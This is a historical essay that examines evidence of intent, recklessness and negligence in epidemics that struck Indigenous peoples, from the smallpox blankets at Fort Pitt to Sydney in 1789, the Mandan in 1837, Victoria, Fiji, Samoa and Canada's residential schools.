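Fenn argues that using smallpox as a weapon was also a familiar idea. One outbreak at Fort Pitt prompted two separate plans within about two weeks. In 1752 the acting governor of French Canada, Charles Le Moyne de Longueuil, had hoped that smallpox would spread among nations that had sided with the English, since it would be "fully as good as an army". In a book published in 1777, a British officer, Robert Donkin, suggested shooting American rebels with arrows dipped in smallpox matter. These examples show that the idea came easily to officers, but they are weaker evidence that anyone carried it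 out, since Longueuil only expressed a wish and Donkin only made a suggestion.

In July 1781 General Alexander Leslie wrote to his commander in Virginia that more than 700 Black refugees with smallpox had come down the river, and that he would "distribute them about the Rebell Plantations". Many of the refugees had escaped slavery and sought British protection. Fenn concludes that the British did exactly what the Americans accused them of. Gill (2004), in *Colonial Germ Warfare*, thinks Leslie's motive was clear but says that nobody knows whether he carried out the plan. Fenn also considers that Leslie may have wanted to be rid of people he could no longer feed, but even then he must have known that they could infect the planters' households. With either motive, he gave very little weight to the sick refugees themselves.

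There were norms against such acts. The leading authorities on the law of war, Hugo Grotius in 1625 and Emmerich de Vattel in 1758, condemned poisoned weapons and the poisoning of water. Gill points out that neither specifically mentioned spreading disease. Fenn replies that people who could barely tell an infection from a poison would have applied the same rule to both. But she also shows that these rules had an exception for people whom Europeans called savages. Vattel thought nations could unite to punish and even exterminate such peoples. European armies had also long allowed themselves more violence against rebels, and Amherst could regard his enemies as both savages and rebels.

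Even so, some contemporaries were uneasy. After the Jamestown physician John Pott allegedly poisoned about 200 Powhatan people at a peace parley in 1623, others "very much blamed" him, although the colonists were at war. In 1775 George Washington's aide called a reported British plan to send infected people out of Boston "unheard-of and diabolical". Someone cut Donkin's footnote out of his book, and it survives in only three known copies. Kelton told Kiger that the gift at Fort Pitt violated "civilized notions of war" even for its time, because smallpox killed women and children as well as fighters.

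Gill infers that officers knew the public would think such acts immoral and tried to hide them. That may be true of Donkin's publisher, but it does not fit Fort Pitt, where Ecuyer signed a bill that stated the purpose openly and Gage approved it. They apparently expected no trouble within the army. The custom of the time may help to explain why they felt so little need for secrecy, but it does not make their intention uncertain, since they could think it lawful to infect their enemies and still intend to do it.

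### An attempt, a wish and an unexplained epidemic

The documents prove that people at Fort Pitt tried to infect their enemies by giving blankets to two envoys who had come to talk, and that Amherst, several hundred miles away, wrote of wanting to extirpate the Indians. Smallpox killed many Delawares, Mingoes and Shawnees in 1763 and 1764, but nobody has shown that the blankets caused any of those deaths. Popular versions of the story go beyond this evidence, claiming that Amherst ordered the blankets in order to exterminate the Indians and that thousands died as a result.

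The gift by itself was an attempted killing, or something close to it. It would be genocide only if the people who took part had specific intent, and the strongest evidence of that intent comes from Amherst, who did not know of the gift. Trent's "desired effect" may have been only the end of the siege. The besiegers had killed soldiers and settlers, and the people in the fort feared for their lives. That fear explains why they wanted to weaken the enemy, and makes it harder to infer that they wanted to destroy the Delawares as a people.

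The Genocide Convention also punishes conspiracy to commit genocide, so by its standards Amherst and Bouquet could be guilty for what they wrote in their July letters, even if Bouquet never handed out a blanket. A court would have to decide whether they had agreed to destroy a people or only to infect a hostile force, which would depend largely on what they meant by "extirpate". Amherst's letter of 16 July is good evidence that they meant to destroy a people, but the defence could use his remarks about driving the Indians away to support a reasonable alternative reading.

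The evidence of intent is unusually good because Trent recorded what was done in his journal and his firm sought reimbursement for the blankets. But any infections would have occurred in Native towns, where nobody kept a register of the sick or traced how the disease spread. Even a doctor who had followed the envoys home might not have known whether a patient caught smallpox from a blanket or from a fighter back from the Juniata. If the disease was already spreading through those towns, the blankets could have changed who fell ill first without adding much to the number who died.

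Intending to spread a virus also does not make it spread more effectively. In 1757, French-allied Potawatomis lost many people to smallpox after a campaign at Lake George and believed that the British had infected them deliberately. Fenn thinks it far more likely that they caught it when they and other French allies attacked prisoners, many of them sick, who were leaving Fort William Henry. That epidemic could have happened without anyone planning it, and close contact with sick prisoners probably spread smallpox far more effectively than the two blankets and a handkerchief given out at Fort Pitt. Kelton thinks that the burning of homes and crops did far more than the blankets to make Native people vulnerable to disease.

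## Disputed epidemics at Sydney Cove in 1789 and on the Upper Missouri in 1837

The Fort Pitt documents prove an attempt to spread smallpox but not that it worked. The epidemic at Sydney Cove twenty-six years later killed a large share of the Aboriginal people around the harbour, but no known document shows that anyone planned it. The source of the 1837 epidemic on the Upper Missouri, a steamboat, is better documented, but that epidemic became famous through a story about the US Army that the records do not support.

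### The outbreak around Sydney Harbour

The First Fleet, eleven British ships sent to found a penal colony, reached Sydney Harbour in January 1788. In April 1789 boat crews began finding Aboriginal bodies in the harbour's coves and inlets. Watkin Tench, a marine officer, described what followed in *A Complete Account of the Settlement at Port Jackson* (1793). The colony's surgeons found pustules like those of smallpox thickly spread on the bodies they examined. Governor Arthur Phillip took a surgeon to a nearby cove where a family lay sick, and brought the two survivors, an old man and a boy, to a house beside the hospital. Tench thought that hunger as well as disease had killed the mother.

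Arabanoo, an Aboriginal man whom the colonists had kidnapped on New Year's Eve 1788, helped nurse the sick and bury the dead. He caught the disease and died on 18 May 1789.

Tench could not explain the outbreak. In a footnote he asked whether the disease was native to the country, or whether French ships, Captain Cook or earlier voyagers on the west coast had brought it. He wrote that nobody in the colony had had smallpox since the fleet left the Cape of Good Hope seventeen months before. He added that "our surgeons had brought out variolous matter in bottles" (smallpox matter for variolation), but he called the idea that this had caused the epidemic "so wild as to be unworthy of consideration".

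Timing counts against some of these possibilities. Australian Geographic's *Defining Moments in Australian History* (2025) treats the timing as a reason to doubt a French source, and Tench pointed out that the French had been gone for more than a year. If they had infected anyone, the colonists should have seen signs of it in 1788. HMS Sirius reached Sydney from the Cape on 2 May 1789, after the first bodies had appeared.

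### The route from the north

The main alternative to a British source is that fishermen from Makassar, in what is now Indonesia, brought smallpox to Australia's north coast, where they gathered sea cucumbers. Judy Campbell argued for this in *Invisible Invaders* (2002). She counted four or five introductions between the 1780s and the 1860s, and attributed the Sydney outbreak to one of them. The short sea crossing supports her theory. A 2026 opinion article in The Spectator Australia that rejects deliberate release puts the crossing at 10 to 15 days, so a man infected just before he sailed could still have been infectious when he landed. The British voyage lasted eight months, so the disease would have had to pass from person to person on board without anyone recording a case.

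The difficulty is that after the landing, the infection had to be carried across the continent on foot and reach Sydney just after the British did. Matthew Nitschke and colleagues tested this with a computer model, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in July 2026. They divided the country into patches with separate populations and simulated the spread of infection between them. Nitschke, Williams and colleagues described an earlier version in *A spatio-stochastic SEIR model of the 1789 smallpox epidemic in Dharawal Country* (2025). It included seasonal travel and let people avoid infected places for a time, but the researchers warned that fragmentary records limited its precision.

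The 2026 simulations started the disease either in the north or at Sydney. According to Flinders University's *Modelling reveals Sydney’s 1789 smallpox outbreak killed up to 220,000 Indigenous Australians*, smallpox from the north was extremely unlikely to reach Sydney, even assuming generous rates of movement and contact. Dagens' *Disease model challenges origin theory for Australia's 1789 smallpox outbreak* reports that the results put the probable start near Sydney in March 1789. The historian Henry Reynolds told Live Science that an arrival from the north at exactly that time "was always improbable".

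This is strong evidence against Campbell's explanation of the 1789 outbreak, though she may be right about later ones. It supports a British source less directly, because the team compared two starting points, and evidence that the epidemic began near Sydney does not establish how the virus got there.

The death toll is much less certain than the place of origin. Flinders University estimates between 40,000 and 220,000 deaths across south-eastern Australia, assuming the disease killed 60 per cent of those infected. Some news reports gave only the higher figure. The survivors around Sydney regrouped quickly. Shane Ingrey, a Dharawal researcher and co-author, points out that the colonists saw Aboriginal people fishing in the harbour again within about a month.

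### Whether it was chickenpox

The medical scientist John Carmody denies that the disease was smallpox, so he does not have to explain how smallpox survived the voyage. The Canberra Times' *Chickenpox blamed for Aboriginal deaths* reports his argument that smallpox could not have been present in so young a colony. Chickenpox could have been present because its virus lies dormant in people who have recovered and can return years later as shingles. A healthy-looking convict could have carried it from England and infected someone at Sydney.

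The absence of cases among the colonists does not show which of the two diseases it was, since most people raised in Britain would have had both in childhood. The one exception was a non-European seaman on the *Supply*, who caught the disease and died, as Kontorovich notes in *Disease Posters*, a page from a hospital museum. This suggests that previous exposure, rather than distance from the sick, protected the others. The lack of cases among the colony's youngest children is harder to explain on either theory, because few of them can have had smallpox or chickenpox before they sailed.

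The number of deaths counts against Carmody's diagnosis of chickenpox. Chickenpox rarely kills on anything like this scale, although it is more dangerous in adults than in children and a hungry population with no previous exposure might suffer badly. According to the foreword to Campbell's book, the settlers knew smallpox from experience and could recognise its scars. Tench's surgeons identified the disease from the pustules on dead bodies and then nursed living patients, so they had a fair chance to notice a mistake. Smallpox remains a much more likely diagnosis than chickenpox.

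### Heat and the surgeons' bottles

If the disease was smallpox and did not come from the north, the bottles are the best-known possible source. Surgeons stored the matter as dried scabs, which they powdered and rubbed into scratches in the skin. According to Smithsonian magazine, the 2026 study suggests that at least one surgeon brought some from England or obtained it at Rio de Janeiro or Cape Town. *Smallpox and Cowpox under the Southern Cross*, a history of smallpox and vaccination in the colony, had already proposed that it came from Cape Town. Even scabs from the Cape would have been about seventeen months old when the epidemic broke out.

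The summer heat makes the bottles a less likely source but does not rule them out. Opponents say that no virus could have lasted so long in an Australian summer. The Daily Declaration, a Christian advocacy site, states that smallpox cannot survive in scabs for more than three weeks at 35°C and about 65 per cent humidity, and that temperatures at Sydney regularly peaked above 40°C in the previous summer. But a peak lasts for a few hours, and the three-week limit applies to scabs that stay hot and damp. A stoppered bottle in a shaded store might have kept its contents cooler and drier. Smallpox scabs can remain infectious for years at room temperature, as the evidence on cloth at Fort Pitt indicated.

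This objection applies equally to accidental and deliberate release from the bottles, so proof that the virus had survived would not show whether anyone released it intentionally.

### Accident or design

Craig Mear in 2008 and Chris Warren in 2014 argued that the smallpox was released deliberately. *Was Sydney's smallpox outbreak of 1789 an act of biological warfare against Aboriginal tribes?*, a summary of Warren's radio talk, says that the epidemic struck peoples who were actively resisting the settlers, and that it may have killed more than 90 per cent of nearby families. Warren also argues that the marines were outnumbered and short of ammunition. A British officer could have known about the use of smallpox as a weapon, since the gift at Fort Pitt came only a generation earlier.

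Tench reports that in March 1789, a few weeks before the epidemic, sixteen convicts armed themselves with tools and clubs and set out for Botany Bay to rob Aboriginal people of their spears and fishing tackle. The people there fought back, killing one convict and wounding seven. Some of the colonists therefore had a motive to spread the disease. But Phillip had the convicts severely flogged for starting the fight, and he took in the sick when the epidemic came. His conduct is good evidence that he did not order anyone to spread the disease, but it does not rule out that a marine or convict did so.

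Doyle and Saunders, in *How the kidnapping of a First Nations man on New Year’s Eve*, trace the epidemic to the day the colonists seized Arabanoo. The dates do not fit well. Smallpox symptoms usually appear about two weeks after infection, but the colonists found no bodies until more than three months after the seizure. Arabanoo, whom the British held from that day, did not fall ill until May. Someone else could have carried the infection away from the beach, but the disease would then have had to spread for weeks without the colonists seeing it.

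Those who argue that the outbreak was accidental have no better records to cite. Kontorovich says there is no known evidence that anyone used the variolous matter, and Australian Geographic says that nobody knows how it could have reached Aboriginal people. A surgeon may have variolated a child who then infected a visitor, or somebody may have stolen or thrown away a bottle of the matter. Alan Williams, a co-author of the 2026 study, told Live Science that the spread may have been accidental because people did not yet understand disease. That reason is weak, because a surgeon who carried smallpox matter to give people smallpox knew that it transmitted the disease.

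Each version implies a different state of mind. Someone who released the matter to kill acted with purpose. A surgeon who saw that visitors might handle an open bottle and left it out anyway was reckless, and one who never thought of it was probably negligent. A surgeon who variolated a child and carefully isolated the patient may not have been at fault. The 2026 study found no formal account of a deliberate release and says that its model cannot provide direct evidence of the colonists' intent. David Ingrey, a senior Dharawal elder, says that many families suspect the disease was spread deliberately and that this "still needs to be looked at". Warren has shown that colonists had a possible means and a possible motive, which justifies the suspicion. But no evidence shows that anyone handled a bottle that April, so historians have no sound basis for choosing between a crime and an accident.

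### The St. Peter's

The Mandan lived in villages of earth lodges on the Missouri River, in what is now North Dakota, beside Fort Clark, a fur company's trading post. In April 1837 the company's steamboat, the St. Peter's, left St. Louis with its yearly cargo of trade goods and supplies. A deckhand fell ill with smallpox early in the voyage. The captain kept him on board and continued upriver, and other passengers, including Arikara women on their way home, caught the disease.

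The boat reached Fort Clark about 19 June. Francis Chardon, the trader in charge, recorded the first Mandan death from smallpox in his journal on 14 July. The gap of about 25 days fits an infection caught at the landing.

Most estimates put the Mandan at 1,600 to 2,000 people before the epidemic and fewer than 150 after it, a loss of more than nine in ten. The nearby Hidatsa and Arikara lost perhaps half their people. The disease then spread upriver to the Assiniboine and Blackfeet. A common estimate for the whole region is at least 17,000 deaths, though nobody made a full count. Smallpox had also struck the Mandan in the early 1780s, so probably only their oldest members were immune.

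The outbreak can be explained without a plan to infect anyone. The company's men knew they had a deadly disease, smallpox, on board, but turning back would have lost them a season's trade. Traders later said they had tried to keep people away from the boat. In one of their stories, which the naturalist John James Audubon wrote down in 1843, an Indian stole a blanket from a dying man on board, and Chardon offered a new one to get it back. The traders had an obvious interest in telling it that way. Even if the story is true, the captain had already taken a serious risk with other people's lives to make a delivery, which is close to a textbook case of recklessness.

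### Churchill's charge against the army

Ward Churchill, a professor of ethnic studies at the University of Colorado, wrote instead, in several works from the 1990s onwards, that the US Army had deliberately given the Mandan infected blankets at Fort Clark. He said that the blankets came from a military infirmary in St. Louis and that army doctors told people to scatter once they fell ill. He put the deaths at more than 100,000.

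The sociologist Thomas Brown checked these claims in *Did the U.S. Army Distribute Smallpox Blankets to Indians?* (2006). Fort Clark was a company trading post with no army garrison or army doctor. Brown found no evidence for the infirmary or the order to scatter. The works Churchill cited did not support him, and one of them, by the demographer Russell Thornton, traced the epidemic to the steamboat. Brown concluded that Churchill had fabricated the episode.

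A University of Colorado committee that investigated several complaints against Churchill was more cautious in its report of May 2006. It did not find misconduct in his general claim that the army had spread smallpox on purpose, because some early reports of what Native people said at the time, and some oral traditions, gave a basis for suspicion. But it found that he had misrepresented his published sources and given details they did not support. It also faulted him for invoking Native oral tradition in his defence when he had not properly cited or examined it in his writing. The university dismissed him in 2007.

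Brown and the committee disagreed less than this may suggest. A historian can treat a tradition of deliberate infection as evidence of what survivors believed. People who watched their families die after a boat arrived had good reason to suspect its crew. But the tradition is not evidence that soldiers, an infirmary or a medical order were involved.

### Lewis Cass and the limits of vaccination

The federal government's better-documented part in the disaster began in May 1832, when Congress passed the Indian Vaccination Act after smallpox had killed great numbers of Pawnees on the central plains. The act provided $12,000 to vaccinate Native peoples. Lewis Cass, the secretary of war, who was in charge of the programme, instructed the Indian agent on the Missouri that no surgeon was to go further upriver than the Mandan under any circumstances, and said he thought the surgeons should not go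 beyond the Arikara. In practice this left out the Mandan and the peoples upriver of them.

J. Diane Pearson argues in *Lewis Cass and the Politics of Disease* (2003) that the programme served the government's wider aims. It protected peoples whom the United States was removing or wanted to settle on reservations, and nations that it regarded as friendly or economically useful. In her account, Cass left out the peoples of the Upper Missouri because protecting them would have done little for those aims.

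There are good reasons to doubt that Cass wanted them to die. Twelve thousand dollars had to cover a large part of the continent. The Mandan villages were more than a thousand miles by river from St. Louis, vaccine lost its strength on long journeys, and surgeons had only a short travelling season. The Arikara had fought American traders and troops in 1823, so Cass could reasonably fear for a surgeon's safety among them. He had little to gain from the destruction of the Mandan, who traded with Americans and whose land the government was not then trying to clear. He could not have known that a particular boat would carry smallpox to them in 1837, after he had left the War Department.

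Those facts count against purpose and practical certainty, but they do not rule out indifference. Cass knew of the Pawnee deaths, and the act he was carrying out existed because smallpox killed Native people in great numbers. His instruction barred surgeons from going beyond a set limit, even if they had vaccine and time to spare. An official who regretted the limit might have planned a second journey for the following year. The government vaccinated thousands of people elsewhere, yet in five years it sent no surgeon to protect the Mandan. If Cass set the limit because money was short, he made a hard choice about whom to save first. If Pearson is right that he set it according to which peoples were useful, he was culpably indifferent, because he gave almost no weight to the likely deaths of those beyond it. Her reading better explains the pattern of the whole programme, though distance and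 danger would have produced much the same limit.

Vaccination was possible in the region. In the autumn of 1837 William Todd, a doctor and trader with the Hudson's Bay Company, heard rumours of the epidemic and began vaccinating Cree people at Fort Pelly, in present-day Saskatchewan, and many of them escaped the disease.

The number of Mandan a surgeon would have saved by vaccinating in 1832 is harder to estimate. Some might have refused him, some of the vaccine might have failed, and children born in the next five years would have needed a later visit. But vaccinating even half the adults would have left some people well enough to carry water and food to the sick.

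No document from 1789 shows what anyone at Sydney did with the surgeons' bottles, so the dispute over intent there has to rest on opportunity and motive. For the Missouri, by contrast, Cass's instruction survives, as do accounts of a boat that continued upriver with smallpox aboard. Churchill's charge drew attention away from both because it made the government's guilt seem to depend on whether soldiers had handed out blankets. Brown's rebuttal cleared the army of that charge but had no bearing on Cass's decision about where the surgeons should stop.

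## Epidemics that officials foresaw or could have stopped

Lewis Cass left one instruction about where the surgeons should stop, and historians have to infer most of his reasons for it. There is more evidence of what officials knew during four later epidemics, in Victoria, Fiji, Samoa and the residential schools of western Canada. In each case, officials could see that people were sick and could have done something to protect others. Some of these officials understood the danger much better than others did, and they are more to blame.

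### Victoria, 1862

On 12 March 1862 the steamship Brother Jonathan, carrying hundreds of gold miners from San Francisco, brought smallpox to Victoria, on Vancouver Island. Many Indigenous people, some from much further north, were camping near the town. Lange (2003), in *Smallpox Epidemic of 1862 among Northwest Coast and Puget Sound Indians*, writes that officials vaccinated as many white people as possible and very few Indigenous people. When people in the camps began to die, the authorities forced the rest to leave. They burned camps and used a gunboat, according to the encyclopedia article *1862 Pacific Northwest smallpox epidemic*. Those expelled carried smallpox home, north as far as southern Alaska and south into Puget Sound.

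The Canadian Encyclopedia estimates that about 14,000 Indigenous people died on the coast, roughly half the population there. Estimates that include the inland plateau exceed 20,000.

The authorities understood contagion. The Hudson's Bay Company, which had governed the region until shortly before, used quarantine against smallpox in the 1780s, as NiCHE's *Quarantine in the Northwest* describes. The eviction is also evidence, since officials evidently wanted the sick away from the town because they could infect it. The same people could obviously infect the villages they were returning to. Someone who had just caught the disease would feel well for about twelve days, long enough to travel far up the coast.

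Officials could have vaccinated the camps in March, or kept the sick and their companions apart near Victoria and fed them until the outbreak ended. This would have required money, vaccine and guards, and settlers would still have faced some danger. Quarantine was a realistic option. Watershed Sentinel's *The Smallpox War* reports that Indigenous leaders at Alert Bay, further up the coast, set aside a nearby island to quarantine people fleeing Victoria, and that this protected their community from the worst of the epidemic.

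The writer Tom Swanky makes the graver charge that land speculators imported smallpox on purpose. According to Shawn Swanky's summary of his account, *April 29 the True Start of European Colonialism in British Columbia*, the speculators were promoting the Bentinck Arm Road, a planned route inland from the coast, and expected to spread the disease along it so that they could take land from the Nuxalk and Tsilhqot'in peoples. If this is true, the speculators acted with purpose, because the deaths were their means of clearing the route. Many people also believe that the colonial response was part of a land grab, but *How a smallpox epidemic forged modern British Columbia*, published in Maclean's, finds no concrete evidence of one.

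The claim that smallpox was imported deliberately is the weakest part of Swanky's charge, because a ship full of miners could easily bring a case without anyone intending it. Colonists did gain land from the epidemic, but people can benefit from a disaster they did not plan. Even if the disease arrived by accident, someone could later have carried it inland on purpose, but that claim would need its own evidence. The Tsilhqot'in who killed colonists in the Chilcotin War of 1864 believed that settlers were deliberately spreading smallpox. In 2018 Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, exonerated six chiefs whom the colonial authorities had hanged for those killings. The exoneration concerned the hangings and does not establish how the epidemic began.

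Robert Boyd, who wrote a standard history of disease on this coast, held that colonists could have avoided the epidemic among Indigenous people and knew it. Van Rijn (2006), in *Lo! the Poor Indian!*, thinks that the colonists may not have consciously tried to devastate the First Nations. He attributes their sporadic or minimal preventive efforts to a mixture of pity, revulsion, "a smug sense of inevitability" and, above all, self-interest. The two accounts are compatible, since colonists could have known that the epidemic was avoidable without wanting it to devastate the First Nations.

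On this evidence the officials who ordered the evictions were at least reckless. They resemble the official in version (c) of the march, who takes a risk he has noticed, and some may have been as certain of deaths as the official in version (b). The case against the governor, James Douglas, is less clear. Global Civic's *BC's Deadly Smallpox Epidemic* defends him on the grounds that he had urged immediate vaccination and was away when police evicted the northerners. Watershed Sentinel, which follows Swanky, replies that he could have imposed a quarantine. Both may be right, in which case Douglas saw the danger and sensibly urged vaccination but failed to impose a quarantine.

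### Fiji, 1875

Several high chiefs ceded Fiji to Britain in October 1874. Two months later the most prominent of them, Ratu Seru Cakobau, visited Sydney at the invitation of Sir Hercules Robinson, who was governing both New South Wales and, temporarily, Fiji. Measles was spreading in the city, and Cakobau and two of his sons caught it. The ship's surgeon diagnosed measles during their nineteen-day voyage home on the warship HMS Dido. The Dido reached Levuka, the capital, around 12 January 1875.

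The colony's acting administrator, Edgar Layard, learned of the measles before anyone landed. *Fiji The Epidemic Questions*, in Hansard, the official record of British parliamentary debates, gives the Admiralty's account. The captain was watching for Layard's arrival and sent him straight to the surgeon, who told him about the disease. Layard did not stop the passengers from going ashore. The new colony had no quarantine regulations and only four medical officers, but he could have asked Cakobau's party to stay on board for two or three weeks. That would have delayed the government's plans and perhaps offended a chief whose help it needed.

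Instead, people came from populous districts to pay their respects to Cakobau. *Epidemics in Fiji's history* (Halter, Nicole and Subramani, 2023) reports that ten days after the landing, Layard met nearly seventy chiefs from the mountainous interior and 130 attendants at the village of Navuso. Some members of the government's party already had the virus. The guests drank from shared bowls of *yaqona*, exchanged gifts and feasted together, and about a dozen of the chiefs then accepted an invitation to see the Dido at Levuka. A few days later the ship took Layard to another island to settle a dispute. One of Cakobau's infected sons went along because he seemed to have recovered.

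The government issued its first warning on 12 February, when nearly a hundred of the 147 men in the native constabulary were already ill. It restricted travel from Levuka's island on 25 February, after travelling officials and labourers had spread the disease across the archipelago. Robinson did not report the outbreak to London until 17 March, and Lord Carnarvon, the colonial secretary, learned of it on 10 May.

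The official count was 40,000 deaths, about a quarter of the population. Halter and colleagues think the true figure is between 30,000 and 40,000, based on the demographer Norma McArthur's calculations. A telegram that reached the London papers in June reported 50,000 deaths, a number Carnarvon would not vouch for.

Many Fijians concluded that the British had brought the disease deliberately. The mountain peoples saw it as a way to kill them and take their land, and the Fiji Times reported the same belief elsewhere. They had reason for suspicion because the chiefs had gone to meet the new government and died after returning home. Some communities refused European medicine and drove out mission teachers, and within a year several mountain peoples were at war with the colonial army.

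The deaths served no British aim that appears in the record. The epidemic killed chiefs through whom the government had planned to rule. A June 1875 newspaper report in Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers, called the loss of the mountain chiefs a "great political evil", because their submission had taken months of negotiation. Settlers ran short of food and labour. The British officers had mixed freely with the people they were infecting, which would make sense if they did not appreciate the danger.

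British ministers disagreed about how to describe the failure. Carnarvon wrote of "grave neglect" and could not decide how to divide it between the navy and the colonial officials. The First Lord of the Admiralty, George Ward Hunt, mostly blamed the colonial officials. He told the House of Commons in August 1876 that the harm came largely from "ignorance rather than inattention or neglect", because everyone on the ship had treated measles as a children's disease. The heaviest penalty anyone received was a letter of disapproval, which the navy sent to the captain and surgeon.

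In criminal law, however, ignorance of a risk can itself be negligent, so Hunt's explanation would clear the men only if a reasonable official would not have known of the risk either. Carnarvon had undermined that defence a year earlier, on 10 June 1875, when, according to Hansard, he told the House of Lords it was "perfectly well known" that diseases with little effect on Europeans were disastrous for isolated peoples. He cited a measles outbreak in the Faroe Islands in the 1840s, which had spared people old enough to have caught the disease 65 years before. He spoke with hindsight, but the Faroese evidence was nearly thirty years old. Ships had also brought deadly diseases to Fiji before. One around 1800 killed a war chief, Ratu Banuve, who received the posthumous title "dead by foreign disease".

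Layard and the ship's officers were probably negligent at the landing. The following month is harder to excuse. People who caught measles when the ship came in would have begun to fall ill in late January, and Layard must have known well before 12 February that the disease was spreading ashore. If he realised what it might do to Fijians and still delayed the warning, he was reckless. The Fiji Times was harsher, accusing senior officials of looking on "with supreme indifference and carelessness".

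Later accounts blamed the victims. Bolton Corney, a senior medical officer, and an 1896 commission both stressed Fijians' supposed apathy, superstition and poor nursing. The physician David Morens disputed these accounts in *Measles in Fiji, 1875* (1998). Halter and colleagues quote his view that "popular racial notions may have overwhelmed scientific evidence and common sense". He also suggested that the Dido may have flown no yellow flag, the signal for disease on board, because there was no quarantine system. The evidence on treatment supports his doubts that Fijian character explained the deaths. Carnarvon said that very few of the sick constables died, because doctors could look after them. Villages on one stretch of coast that worked closely with a settler family had no measles deaths.

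### Western Samoa, 1918

New Zealand had occupied German Samoa, the larger, western part of the Samoan islands, since 1914. The supply ship Talune left Auckland for the islands on 30 October 1918, during the deadly second wave of the influenza pandemic. New Zealand's governor-general appointed the three-man Samoan Epidemic Commission (1919), which took sworn evidence on the epidemic that followed.

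Influenza was widespread in Auckland but was not yet a notifiable disease there, so the Talune sailed with a clean bill of health. The port health officer at Suva, in Fiji, found cases on board and quarantined the ship. Officials at Levuka did the same. When the ship reached Apia, the capital of Western Samoa, on 7 November, at least six passengers had influenza and three of them were seriously ill. The port health officer, Captain Atkinson, had everyone file past him while he checked names off a list. The second officer got out of bed for the inspection and went back afterwards. Atkinson let the passengers land, and one of them, whom he had advised to go home, died the next day.

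The captain of the Talune told Atkinson only about colds and seasickness and kept quiet about the two quarantines. The chief steward said that nobody had been able to go ashore at Suva, but Atkinson assumed the problem was in Suva rather than on the ship and did not ask what it was. He had never done the job before, had no instructions from his superior, and did not know that the port had any health regulations. The regulations the local police chief was enforcing listed influenza as a dangerous disease.

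New Zealand made influenza notifiable on 6 November, but nobody radioed Samoa. The Talune reached Apia two days later, on 8 November New Zealand time (7 November in Samoa). Atkinson said he would have refused to pass the ship if he had known.

By 31 December, 7,542 people had died, a little under 20 per cent of the population. The dead included nearly 30 per cent of the men and about 10 per cent of the children. The commissioners believed that later deaths brought the total to about 8,500, or 22 per cent.

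The commissioners found that Atkinson, the ship's captain, and New Zealand's health department, defence department or both had failed in their duty. They estimated that checking the temperature of everyone on a ship of that size would have taken about an hour. If Atkinson had done it, they wrote, no qualified officer could have let the ship in at once "without being guilty of criminal carelessness". Because he did not, he never learned the facts that would have made his decision reckless. Both he and the departments in New Zealand were negligent. The captain knew more than Atkinson did and concealed it, but he testified that he had not known influenza was infectious. The commissioners did not say whether they believed him.

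Two weeks later, when the administrator, Colonel Robert Logan, could see people dying all around him, he had to decide whether to ask the Americans for help. Commander John Poyer, the American governor of the eastern islands, had at least three naval doctors and many trained orderlies ten hours away by steamer. On 20 November Poyer sent a radio message that ended by asking whether he could be of any service. The commissioners accepted that Logan might have read this as an offer to help one sick American woman, but they thought he should have asked for help anyway. On 28 November Logan cut off radio contact with the Americans, who had refused to accept his mail without a quarantine. He said his only fit operator needed rest, but the operator testified that he was working six hours a day and that the order saved him no time.

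The commissioners concluded that Logan either did not know the situation at the radio station or had acted "in a moment of exasperation". They also found that he had done splendid work feeding villagers and had buried the dead himself. He was therefore not simply indifferent to Samoan lives. But he knew that people were dying for lack of care, so if he let his anger keep doctors away, he was reckless about the lives they might have saved. He later dismissed the Samoans' resentment as temporary, writing in a 1919 report quoted by NZ On Screen that "like children, they will get over it".

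### What American Samoa's escape proves

American Samoa lies about 50 kilometres from Western Samoa, and families moved constantly between the two, yet nobody in American Samoa died of the pandemic. McLane (2013), in *Paradise Locked*, explains how Poyer kept it out. He had no orders from Washington, but he followed the news in daily radio bulletins and newspapers that came by ship, and at the end of October he quarantined all arrivals. The mail ship *Sonoma* arrived on 3 November. Fourteen people aboard had fallen ill since it left San Francisco, and one had died. Poyer isolated the two who were still sick and kept the passengers bound for Western Samoa in quarantine for five days.

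| | Western Samoa | American Samoa |
|---|---|---|
| Population | About 38,300 in September 1918 | 8,058 in 1920 |
| Government | New Zealand officers running a former German plantation colony | A US naval commandant who ruled through the chiefs |
| Shipping | Much more freight, through Apia | 55 to 65 overseas ships a year before the war |
| First infected ship | Talune, 7 November: sick passengers landed | Sonoma, 3 November: the navy isolated the sick |
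| Influenza deaths | About 8,500 | None |

The comparison shows that officials in these islands could recognise the danger and keep the disease out with the medicine and communications of 1918. Since people on both sides of the border were equally vulnerable, mass death in Samoa was not inevitable once the pandemic reached the Pacific.

Western Samoa might not have been able to keep influenza out for good, even with a quarantine like American Samoa's. Apia had more ships, more foreign traders who disliked quarantine, and a far larger population to protect. Poyer also depended on Samoan chiefs, who organised boat patrols to turn away canoes from the west, and New Zealand had no such relationship with the chiefs in Western Samoa. McLane thinks American Samoa could have shared its neighbour's fate with a little bad luck. Its quarantine against measles had failed in 1911, when about 24 in every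 thousand people on the main island died. But on 7 November Atkinson only needed to hold one ship, and even a few weeks' delay would have given Apia time to prepare.

Poyer's conduct is evidence of what a reasonable official could have noticed, but not of what Atkinson did notice. The commissioners found that doctors and the public in Apia had no particular knowledge of the pandemic's severity until people opened the mail that came on the Talune. The deaths don't reveal Atkinson's state of mind either, because the same deaths would have followed if he had understood the danger and ignored it for his own convenience, or if he had wanted the Samoans dead.

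### Tuberculosis in Canada's residential schools

Tuberculosis killed pupils in Canada's residential schools over many years, unlike the influenza that reached Western Samoa in a day. Churches ran these schools with government money to assimilate Indigenous children. In the spring of 1907 Peter Bryce, the chief medical officer of the Department of Indian Affairs, inspected 35 of the schools on the prairies. He also asked every principal what had become of past and present pupils (Bryce 1907, *Report on the Indian Schools of Manitoba and the Northwest Territories*).

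Fifteen schools replied. They had been open fourteen years on average, and of the 1,537 pupils they reported on, 24 per cent were dead and another 7 per cent were in poor health. In almost every reply that gave a cause of death, the cause was tuberculosis. Bryce reported that 69 per cent of former pupils at File Hills, the school with the fullest record, had died. His table lists 21 deaths among 31 pupils and his description of the pupils adds up to 22, but the share is about seven in ten either way.

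Bryce's main figure, that nearly 25 per cent of pupils had died, included former pupils who died after they left the schools. It was neither an annual death rate nor a count for all 35 schools. Modern summaries sometimes misstate it. The First Nations Child & Family Caring Society's page *Report on the Indian Schools of Manitoba and the Northwest Territories*, for example, says that nearly 25 per cent of pupils died while in the schools. Tuberculosis was also epidemic on the reserves, as FNESC (2015), an Indigenous education body, notes in its teaching materials, so some of these children would have died of it at home. Bryce had no comparison group that could show how many, but he did find a close connection between pupils' health at school and their early deaths afterwards.

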